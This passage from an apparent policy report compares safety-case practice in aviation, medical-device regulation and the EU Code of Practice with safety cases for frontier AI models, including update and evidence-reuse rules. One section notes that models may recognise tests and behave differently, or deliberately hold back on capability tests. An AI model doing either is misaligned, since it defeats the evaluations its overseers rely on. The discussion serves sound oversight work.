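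His criticisms spread beyond defence. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, reproduces the shortcomings and traps that the Review identified in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. But Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry reviewed and rejected the idea of a "Risk Case", and the 2024 procedure still uses the old names.

### Do safety cases work?

Haddon-Cave thought that the safety case had been the best opportunity to save the Nimrod aircraft and that safety cases remain invaluable. Critics of safety cases cite the same accident as evidence that the method produces false confidence. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* page, for example, uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

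Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2016), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examines how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they ask for. Hawkins (2025), *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises her objections. The main one is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because an author who begins with the claim that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. Leveson also objects that engineers often write the case after the design is complete, when they can no longer influence the design and are under more pressure to show that it is safe, and that many treat the task as producing a document.

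The Nimrod safety case fits this description closely. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

It is unclear whether other methods avoid the problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 mailing-list discussion of Leveson's argument, one participant noted that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases. He saw no systematic bias in how assessors handled the safety cases. This is one practitioner's impression, but Leveson's claim does need evidence that reviewers wrongly accept systems more often under safety cases than under a checklist of required precautions.

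In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the criticism about confirmation bias credible, but dismiss the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no company would pay to develop the same aircraft twice, with and without a safety case, to compare the results. In a review across several industries, Sujan (2016) also cites studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee companies.

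NASA commissioned the main attempts to fill this gap. They concern "assurance cases", which are arguments of the same type but can cover security and other properties as well as safety. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) describes twelve uses from different fields and reviews the methods for evaluating such cases. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) directly addresses their effectiveness.

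In that second study, Rinehart and colleagues extract seven claims about the value of assurance cases, which Habli and colleagues list. They include claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make it clearer who is responsible for what, and offer an efficient route to certification. All seven rest on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work, so they show what experienced people believe about assurance cases, not whether they reduce accidents. Some are too vague to test. For example, "successful where suitable" is hard to disprove because almost any failure can be explained by saying that the assurance case was unsuitable. The claim most relevant to this report is that assurance cases organise information more effectively, but it doesn't distinguish cases that include their evidence from cases that refer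 to it.

Hawkins responds to Leveson by changing how engineers write the argument. After adding each layer of claims, the author must look for challenges before going further. A "rebuttal" is evidence that a claim is false. An "undercutting" challenge casts doubt on the link between a claim and its support but leaves open whether the claim is true. Against the belief that 30 years of flying proved the Nimrod safe, the ruptured duct on XV227 is a rebuttal, and the observation that engineers had modified the aircraft during those years is an undercutting challenge. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The example shows how the method works, but not that it would have changed the minds of a team as sure of its aircraft as the Nimrod's was.

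Hawkins also separates the argument that engineers have controlled the hazards from the argument that their evidence is trustworthy. He says mixing the two produces long, rambling documents in which readers lose sight of the risk. The main document can then present the argument about hazards and link to a separate argument about each test, for readers who want to know how good the test was.

### What AI developers have missed

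Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers writing safety cases for frontier AI have adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases but little of the practice. These researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to the success of safety cases in older industries, and Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if they leave out the methods those industries used. They object to the late start of most AI safety cases and to several omissions that bear directly on the Nimrod.

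One problem is the lack of systematic hazard analysis. In older industries, engineers identify hazards before they argue that a system is safe. In the AI literature, the paper finds, researchers tend to start from catastrophic capabilities and define harm inconsistently. The paper's example is a model that has learned the wrong goal. It is unclear whether this is a hazard whenever it occurs or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

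Another is the hazard log, a continually updated record of hazards and of what engineers have done about each. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep one, since they already publish evaluations, system cards and posts about safety concerns. But unlike a system card, which comes out once, at release, a hazard log stays in use, with somebody responsible for each unfinished action. Under Defence Standard 00-56, a contractor that finds a hazard outside its control must enter it in the log and tell the other party, and the entry stays open until the hazard's owner confirms that the risk is low enough. This rule would have helped in the uplift trial, where two teams each assumed that the other had tested the filters, because the trial team could not have closed the entry on that assumption.

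The paper also recommends that a named person, the risk owner, accept whatever risk remains. In its example, a developer can't remove all the material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback and, knowing that this method is imperfect, adds a technique that teaches the model to reason about safety rules. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The example is a useful illustration of record-keeping, but it gives the risk owner very little basis for a decision because it doesn't measure how much each step reduces the risk.

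Feakins and colleagues warn that without such records, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for a regime that produced documents at the expense of real safety. They don't accuse AI researchers of aiming for this, and they credit them with rigorous testing, but they are concerned about inferring safety from test results. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

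That comparison is right about aircraft, but applying it to AI requires knowledge that developers only partly have. Engineers can usually explain how a design decision makes an engine safer. AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour, so they rely on tests more than aircraft makers do. According to the paper, many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly on systems this uncertain. The paper's advice on keeping records, assigning hazards to people and starting early doesn't depend on those methods, and developers could follow it now.

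### Where an aircraft is a poor guide

Airframes change slowly. The design changes that led to the loss of XV230 were about ten years apart, and BAE Systems and the Ministry had four years to write the safety case. A careful report on the fleet in 2005 would have stayed broadly accurate for some time. AI developers replace models within months and can change filters or tools within days, so a report that took even a few weeks to review might describe a system that was no longer running.

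The speed of change also makes past experience less useful. The Nimrod safety case relied too much on the aircraft's 30-year record, but a new model has no record at all, and its predecessor's is weak evidence. "Safe anyway" is therefore an even worse argument for a successor model than it was for the Nimrod.

After an AI accident, a developer that has kept the exact snapshot, along with its prompts, tools and filters, can run the system again and test it repeatedly. This would give investigators one advantage over those who examined XV230's crash site, because enemy forces cut that examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

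Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to plan for the changes they expect and to assess the safety impact of every change, planned or not. Engineers can examine each major modification in full when an aircraft has only one a decade. An AI developer that changes its model every few weeks can't do this, so it needs limits set in advance, such as the margin for further training in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

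## Filings that plan for change: medical-device software and dynamic safety cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. It lets device makers cite confidential evidence that another company has filed, and lets makers of AI-enabled software get approval for some updates in advance. Researchers have proposed a similar way to keep frontier AI safety cases up to date.

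### Master files

A device maker often depends on a supplier, perhaps for a plastic or for sterilisation. The FDA needs details of the supplier's material or process, which the supplier may not want to share with its customer. FDA's *Device Master Files* describes how the supplier can send this information straight to the FDA, which gives the file a number that the device maker cites in its own application. A master file can also hold data from laboratory or clinical studies, and several applicants can cite the same file.

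The device maker needs the supplier's permission to refer to the supplier's file. The supplier writes a letter of authorisation that gives the file number, names the device and sets any further restrictions. The device maker includes the letter in its application, which allows the FDA's reviewer, but not the device maker, to open the file. For the riskiest class of device, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines an application as including everything "incorporated by reference" in it. Australia's offshore regulator, by contrast, treats only the operator's description of a study as part of the safety case.

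This kind of reference is acceptable under several conditions, the most important of which is that an independent reviewer can read the source. The supplier also has to notify its clients before it changes its product or process, since a client could otherwise unknowingly sell a device that differs from the one the FDA approved. Once the FDA has relied on the file and approved the device, the supplier can't withdraw its permission. An incomplete or inaccurate file can count against the device maker, even though the device maker has never seen it.

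The FDA's sample letter identifies the file by number but gives no version or date, even though suppliers can amend their files. Clients therefore rely on the supplier remembering to notify them of changes. A reference to an AI evaluation should probably specify a fixed version and come with a duty to report changes.

Master files would suit some AI evaluations well. A laboratory that ran an uplift trial with hazardous tasks could file its report with a regulator, and several developers could cite the report without seeing the tasks. But Britain, for example, has no frontier AI regulator to review such a file.

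Medical devices built on general-purpose AI models have a related problem. The FDA published a discussion paper about them in August 2026, but it sets no rules. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), these devices can change when their model, prompts or guardrails change, and many device makers use another company's model without knowing much about its training data or architecture. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own. A duty to notify clients before a change, like the one for master files, would help device makers, but a supplier that updates its model every few weeks could send notices faster than its clients can retest.

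### Predetermined change control plans

A company that significantly changes a medical device generally needs a new FDA authorisation, and getting one can be slow. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a consultancy's review of one quarter, found a median wait of 170.5 days on the most common route and 29 days on a shorter route for some changes to existing devices.

A company can avoid some of these submissions by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA reviews the two together, and if it authorises both, the company can later make the changes listed in the plan without filing again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts of a plan in detail, and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps all three.

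The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The company also has to state how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same updates.

The modification protocol explains how, for each change, the company will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update to users. The company has to set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data away from the people who train the model. If a change fails its tests and the cause lies in the plan itself, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change.

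The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is, because changes that are harmless individually could be harmful together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and stays within the permitted margin, the maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases it without a new submission.

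In the second version of the example, the maker retrains the model and finds that the false alarms and the detection rate haven't changed, but that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this improvement, but needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Neither of the plan's two measurements would have revealed the new ability.

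A planned change can also need a new submission. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. An AI developer that replaced the graders in an uplift trial halfway through a series of models would be in much the same position.

The FDA expects companies to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original device's alarm catches 90 per cent of emergencies, the plan allows a loss of 2 percentage points, and each update loses 1.5 points. If the company compared each version only with the one before it, five updates would pass and the alarm would then catch only 82.5 per cent. Compared with the original, the second update would fail because the total loss would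 be 3 points. Any rule that a new version must be about as safe as an old one, including the EU Code of Practice's "similarly safe or safer" test, has to specify which old version is the baseline.

The plan is a stand-alone section of the application, with its own title and version number, and the FDA's authorisation letter cites both. If the company later applies for a change outside the plan, it can refer to earlier submissions for anything that hasn't changed. It must summarise the updates it has already made under the plan, so that the reviewer knows what the device now does, but the FDA doesn't intend to review those updates again. The FDA therefore wants the plan itself in one place, but can accept references for the rest because it holds the earlier submissions.

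Unlike the guidance, an authorised plan is binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the plan becomes part of the device's description, so companies must carry out updates exactly as specified. According to the FDA, a device that departs from its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the agency could seize it.

At least one company has used a plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, on data from patients who weren't in the training set. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

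Most companies don't have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The share seems to be rising. Innolitics counted plans in 30 of 295 clearances in 2025 (about 10 per cent) and in 12 of 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 (about 14 per cent). The two counts use different methods, so the trend is rough. Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what was holding companies back, but many may be unable to describe their next update precisely enough a year ahead.

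Outsiders also see little of the plans that exist. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries for 34 devices. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may cover both, but a hospital comparing products can't tell from the summaries.

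### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep AI safety cases current. They adapted methods used for self-driving cars, where engineers attach measurements to the claims in a safety case, and tried them on a template for cyberattack risk. The proposal has four main steps, which the uplift trial can illustrate with invented figures.

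1. The developer ties an indicator to each claim that could stop being true. Suppose the claim is that novices with the model complete fewer than 10 percentage points more tasks than novices without it. The developer can't repeat a trial with human novices every week, so it uses an automated biology test as a stand-in.
2. It sets a threshold in advance, such as a rise of 3 points on the biology test over the snapshot used in the trial.
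3. Software checks the indicators and also checks whether the evidence still matches the claim. The trial's record gives the snapshot, the tools and the version of the filters. If a product team switches on web search, the record no longer matches the running system, and the software flags the claim even if every score looks fine.
4. A person reviews the flagged claim and decides whether to repeat the trial, weaken the claim or take the model out of use.

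The matching in the third step would catch the error from the earlier example, in which a chat app with web search relied on a trial run without web search. The matching works only for settings that the developer has recorded in a form that software can compare.

The later paper *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes the review stage of this procedure for autonomous systems. A software update or a persistent alert reopens the affected claims. Engineers collect the changes, monitoring logs and incident reports, and rank the claims by how much they matter for safety and how much new evidence would cost. They then decide whether each claim needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review. Ranking would matter even more for a language model, since one round of training can reopen nearly every claim.

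*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a reusable pattern for AI systems that keep changing. It combines indicators and alert thresholds with claims that compare a new configuration to the previous one. All evidence carries a date and an automatic link to earlier versions. The pattern also calls for controls on rollback (returning to the previous version), so the reviewer in the fourth step can act while a trial is running.

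Indicators can also change how confident a developer is in a claim. Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, proposes a rule under which confidence grows while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when it doesn't. The paper illustrates the rule with a simulation of software that detects construction cones. A detector sees cones constantly, so an uneventful month is real evidence that it works, but such a month is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. After 1,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is still about 0.3 per cent, and lowering it to one in ten million would take about 30 million such tests. A developer who raised confidence after every uneventful month would be repeating the mistake of those who believed the Nimrod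 was "safe anyway".

The most detailed trial of automatic checks comes from medicine. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators have told companies to control changes without specifying which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or at what thresholds. Their system compares every retrained model with a fixed reference, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm covers the model already in use.

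They tested it on software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original model caught 72.3 per cent of cases. A later version caught 70.2 per cent, which was above the 66 per cent minimum but more than the permitted 1.5 points below the original, so the system sent that version to clinicians. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the data, the share of cases caught fell to 42.8 per cent. The system rejected that version and issued an alarm about the released one. But a standard measure of how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones fell only from 0.922 to 0.912, so a company that tracked this measure alone would have missed the failure.

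Afdideh and colleagues designed most of these scenarios to produce a particular decision, so the results mainly show that the rules work as written. They also ran a more natural test of whether the system could tell one hospital's patients from another's. In batches of 500 or more, it detected every change of hospital and gave no false alarms. The system detects only changes in the incoming data, so it would miss a change in how that data relates to illness.

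Neither Zacchi nor Afdideh and colleagues tried their methods on a frontier model. Such a trial would be useful because choosing the indicators is likely to be the difficult part. Engineers can eventually check cone detection and sepsis prediction against right answers, but nobody can check the biology test against the number of weapons that novices built.

### When an old test supports a claim about a new model

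An old test result can support a claim about a new snapshot if the differences between the two systems have no effect on the result, make the new snapshot safer, or reduce safety by less than the margin in the original claim. The test must also still be able to reveal a problem.

Suppose that in the uplift trial, the novices with the model completed 3 points more tasks, and the upper end of the statistical uncertainty was 6 points. The claim allows anything below 10, so the margin is just under 4. If the developer has good reason to think that further training adds at most 1 point and web search at most 2, the old trial still supports the claim, provided the two effects simply add up. They may not, because training that makes a model better at searching also makes web search more useful, so the developer needs an estimate for the combination. The FDA asks for the same thing in its impact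 assessment.

**Higher capability** reduces the margin fastest. A finding that a model can't do something also applies to a weaker model with the same tools, but not to a stronger one. "Weaker" has to refer to the capability in question, because a small model trained on biology papers may be worse than its predecessor at everything except biology. The automated biology test can help show that a new snapshot is no stronger, but only if the developer knows that scores on the test rise and fall with the results of real trials. With only one or two trials to compare against, that is largely a guess. A company relies heavily on such comparisons when it argues that an earlier risk assessment still holds for a new model, as Anthropic does in some of its update analyses.

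**Better prompting and tools** can make a result out of date without any change to the weights. The original test used the methods the testers had, so its result is a lower limit on what the model can do with better ones. For example, the AI Security Institute found that scores depend on the computation allowed at inference. Developers can prepare by testing with better tools and more computation than the product will have, so that the deployed product can improve for a while before it reaches the level they tested. But users also discover prompting methods that the developer doesn't know about, and an automatic check can't detect this because no file in the developer's systems changes. Evidence about capability therefore needs an expiry date even if the model stays the same.

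**Changed safeguards** affect only some of the evidence. A new filter doesn't alter the result of an uplift trial that was run with the filters off, but it does require new evidence that the filters work. The developer can rerun every known attack within hours to check whether the new filter has lost any of the old protection. Those attacks weren't designed to exploit weaknesses specific to the new filter, which the attackers who matter will look for, so the developer also needs people who know how the filter works to make new attempts to break it.

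A **saturated test** is one on which models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If the old snapshot answers 97 of 100 biology questions correctly and the new one answers 98, the new one could still be far more capable. It could gain at most 3 points, so an alert set for gains above 3 points would never trigger.

An uplift trial can saturate too, and the failure is easier to miss. If the tasks are so easy that novices complete 92 per cent of them without the model, the model can add at most 8 points, so the trial can't disprove a claim that it adds fewer than 10. This could happen gradually if the comparison group searches the web and the tools available there improve. When a test saturates, the developer needs a harder one. It should keep old snapshots so that it can run them on the new test and compare the scores.

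Models that recognise tests undermine comparisons between snapshots. Suppose the old and new snapshots both behave well in 99 per cent of tests, but the new one recognises far more of them as tests. The automatic check passes, but the new score supports a much weaker claim because the model may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real. The same problem can affect capability tests if a model holds back on purpose.

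Medical regulation offers little help with AI models that recognise tests and behave differently in them. The FDA's rule about separating test data stops a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't address this problem, which devices such as intensive-care alarms don't have. An AI developer can track how often a model mentions that it is in a test and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Neither method is reliable if the model recognises tests without mentioning it. Until there is a better method, a rise in test recognition should count as a reason to reopen every claim about the model's behaviour, whatever its scores.

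### What a plan can foresee

A plan works best for changes that the developer chooses and can describe in advance. For a frontier model, these might include doing a limited amount of further training, regularly updating a filter, adding a named tool, or giving access to a named group of customers. The developer can set the tests and pass marks for each change before it has any stake in the result. This matters because a team with a finished model and a launch date will be tempted to find reasons to accept a slightly worse score.

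Changes to a system's intended use are much harder to plan for. The FDA thinks it would struggle to assess most such changes in advance, so it generally wants plans to stay within the device's authorised uses. In one of its examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs a new submission before patients can use it directly. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary on its uses. Developers train new models largely to do things the old ones couldn't, and often nobody has listed the new abilities in advance. Such a plan would therefore suit the updates between major releases better than the releases themselves, which need a new argument and usually new tests.

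Some changes come from outside the company, such as when someone publishes a new way around the filters or a biologist points out a route to a weapon that the risk model left out. The developer can't write a test for these in advance, but it can commit to reopening the safety case when they occur. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case in operational use list such triggers, including new information about threats, jumps in capability, model updates and wider deployment. It also recommends that the safety case specify the model version, setting and level of capability beyond which it no longer applies.

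A trigger is useful only if the developer can act on it. The FDA asks device makers whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. A company that runs a model on its own servers can return it to an earlier version within hours, if that version is still safe given the new information, but it can't do so once it has let people download the weights.

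## The European Union's Model Report

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give regulators a Model Report for each of their most advanced models, arguing that the model's risks are acceptable. The report's content is close to that of a safety case. The Code also has fairly detailed rules on which parts a company must write out in the report, which it may leave in other documents, and when it can rely on an older model's assessment to release a new one.

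The legal basis is the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which means risk from the most capable models that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts wrote the Code to explain how to meet these duties. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists the publication date as 10 July 2025 and describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that sign it can demonstrate compliance by following it, while others have to demonstrate compliance another way.

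Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rules on Model Reports in Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks.

### What the company must write out

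The core of a Model Report is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. For the uplift trial, the justification might rest on the 10-point limit, and it would no longer hold if someone switched on web search.

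Even this core depends on the company's safety framework, which defines acceptable risk. Companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Frameworks have version numbers and changelogs, but Commitment 7 doesn't require a Model Report to name the version it relies on. If a company later loosened a threshold, a reader who opened the current framework would judge the earlier decision by the looser threshold.

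The rules on evidence are stricter. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the company describes the tasks, the scoring, how it ran the test and the methods it used to draw out the model's full abilities. It also compares the scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where it can. A one-sentence summary of the uplift trial with a link to an internal page would fall well short of these requirements.

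Companies must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Random selection stops a company from choosing its most flattering transcripts, but five samples can easily miss grading errors. If graders had misjudged one transcript in twenty, five samples would include a misjudged one only about 23 per cent of the time, and raising that to 95 per cent would take about 60 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and companies must always include any transcript that materially affects their understanding of a risk.

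Much of the rest of the report identifies the system. The company describes the model's capabilities, its training and how it differs from the company's other models. It provides the system prompt, lists the versions on the market and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. It also describes how its safeguards work, their limitations, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Readers should then be able to tell whether "the model" includes its tools, which was unclear to the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case.

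### What may stay in other documents

A company may refer to relevant information that it has already given the AI Office in another report or notification. The AI Office therefore has the source, and the FDA accepts references to earlier submissions for the same reason. The Code doesn't require these references to specify a version, a date or the conditions under which a result holds, but a careful company would include all three.

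Reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers can also stay separate. The company must provide any available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and a working link is enough. The evaluators still control the publication of their findings, and the company doesn't endorse a report by linking to it. But the Code doesn't require an archived copy, so the link may not preserve a record of what the company knew at release.

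Companies can also reuse their own earlier work. Before releasing a model, they must identify its systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and start again. They don't have to repeat any part of the model's previous assessments that is "still appropriate". The Code gives no test for this, so the company decides. The conditions in the previous section for carrying evidence over to a new snapshot would be a sensible test.

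One Model Report can cover several models, but only if a reader couldn't understand the risk assessment and safeguards for one without referring to the others. For example, a small model trained to imitate a large one might share the large one's report if the company had tested only the large one for weapons knowledge and argued that the small one knows less. The Code counts versions of a model with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model, so one report normally covers them all without this exception.

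### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

Developers often release models that are weaker than ones they already offer, such as a cheaper version for simple tasks. Appendix 2 of the chapter allows them to skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". They apply the rule separately to each systemic risk.

An older model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

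1. It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
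3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After working through the possible risks, the company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. On every relevant lightweight benchmark, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
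3. The company knows of no difference between the two models, for example in their tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainties such as measurement error.

If a model passes, the company must still write a Model Report justifying its claim that both sets of conditions hold. For that risk, however, it doesn't need to have independent evaluators test the model before release or give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. It may also be able to skip the six-monthly update and the public summary. These exemptions mostly reduce outside scrutiny, and the company is the first to judge whether it qualifies for them.

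Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer releases Model A in March after a full assessment and sends the AI Office its Model Report. In June it wants to release Model B, a smaller model with the same tools and filters. Model A scored 62, 55 and 48 per cent on three biology benchmarks, and Model B scores 57, 49 and 44, each with a possible error of 2 points. Even if Model A's true scores were 2 points lower and Model B's were 2 points higher, Model B would be no better on any benchmark, with 59, 51 and 46 against 60, 53 and 46. The developer also finds no new route to a weapon and no other relevant difference. Model B therefore counts as similarly safe or safer for biological risk, and its report can refer to the uplift trial in Model A's report.

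In August, the developer connects Model B to a service that carries out laboratory experiments by remote control. The weights and benchmark scores haven't changed, but a novice who lacked the hands-on skill for a procedure could now have a machine do it, which is a materially different route to harm. The new tool is also a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. Each version counts separately in the Code's model comparisons, so the developer can't rely on the June result. It has to assess the connected version in full and look for independent evaluators. It could still reuse the parts of the old trial that tested planning, if they remain appropriate.

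As the failed example shows, the benchmark condition is weak on its own. It is also the easiest condition to meet when a test has saturated. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should keep companies from relying on saturated tests, if they retire old tests promptly.

The rule specifies a baseline but does not make clear whether Model B could become the reference for the next model. A strict reading would rule it out, because a reference from after July 2025 needs a full assessment and Model B skipped part of one. A looser reading would allow the gradual drift that the FDA guards against by comparing each new version with the original device. The AI Office could close this gap by requiring every comparison to use a model that outsiders have tested.

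A model from before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody wrote a Model Report for it. This problem is limited, because a new model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is now far behind the frontier. Siméon Campos's *The EU Code of Practice* describes the clause on safer models as broad and names it as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

A reference can also lose its status. If someone finds an easy way around Model A's filters in September, for example, the developer has six months to find another reference for Model B or complete everything it skipped. The six months apply only to the skipped work. If the discovery makes Model B's own risks unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it before going any further.

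### Updates and deadlines

A company must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A new finding that casts doubt on the original tests also counts, as does any failure condition the company listed in the report.

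| Event | What the company owes the AI Office | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | The full Model Report | By the time of release |
| Release with a permitted delay | An interim report, then the full one | Interim report without delay, full report up to 15 business days late |
| A deliberate change that undermines the justification | A new assessment and an updated report | Complete before the change reaches the market |
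| Any other event that undermines it | An updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| No such event, but the model is among the company's most capable | An updated report | At least every six months, with three exceptions |

The first exception to the six-month rule covers models whose capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report. The second applies if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month. The third covers models that count as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified, so qualifying on biological risk alone isn't enough. A company that replaces its best model every few months may rarely have to write a six-monthly update. Its new models will need their own reports, but the older ones may stay in use with reports that nobody has revisited.

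The first exception also has a weakness, because new prompting methods or attacks on the filters can make an unchanged model riskier. The company would then have to notice one of the other triggers, which is why the Code also requires it to monitor models after release.

An updated report must contain the updated information under all the main headings, based on a full assessment. It must also come with a changelog that gives the version number, the date and the reasons for each change, but the changelog can't replace the report.

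The company must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which means it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A slow approval process therefore delays the start of the five days, although the company must still finish the update within a reasonable time.

The 15-day delay is available only if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification, the conditions under which it would fail, the account of the decision and any information about material changes to the wider risks. It doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so for about three weeks the AI Office may have the justification without the supporting evidence while people are already using the model. The delay is reasonable for a minor release, but the Code doesn't limit it to minor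 releases.

### The full report, the public summary and the records

The AI Office sees the full Model Report. Companies may redact it only where national security law requires, so they can't withhold hazardous test details or trade secrets from the Office.

People outside the AI Office may see a summary, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Companies can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They have to publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and not at all for a similarly safe or safer model. The public therefore can't count on being able to follow the argument from evidence to conclusion, and depends more on what companies publish voluntarily or under laws elsewhere, such as California's.

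In addition to the report, companies must keep a larger set of records that the AI Office can request. They must write detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and, as far as they know, how other software uses it. They must keep these descriptions up to date and retain them for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but they don't have to collect this second group of records "in one medium or place" until the AI Office asks.

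This relief applies to the record of decisions but not to the evaluation descriptions, which a company can't leave scattered across internal pages and assemble after an incident. The record is arguably the part investigators would most want in its original form, because a company that first compiles its reasons after something has gone wrong will be tempted to make them look better than they were.

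### Impact assessments for fundamental rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to produce a different document. Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* reproduces the official text. Before first using such a system, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. In similar cases, they may rely on their own earlier assessment or one by the system's provider, but they must update it if the facts have changed.

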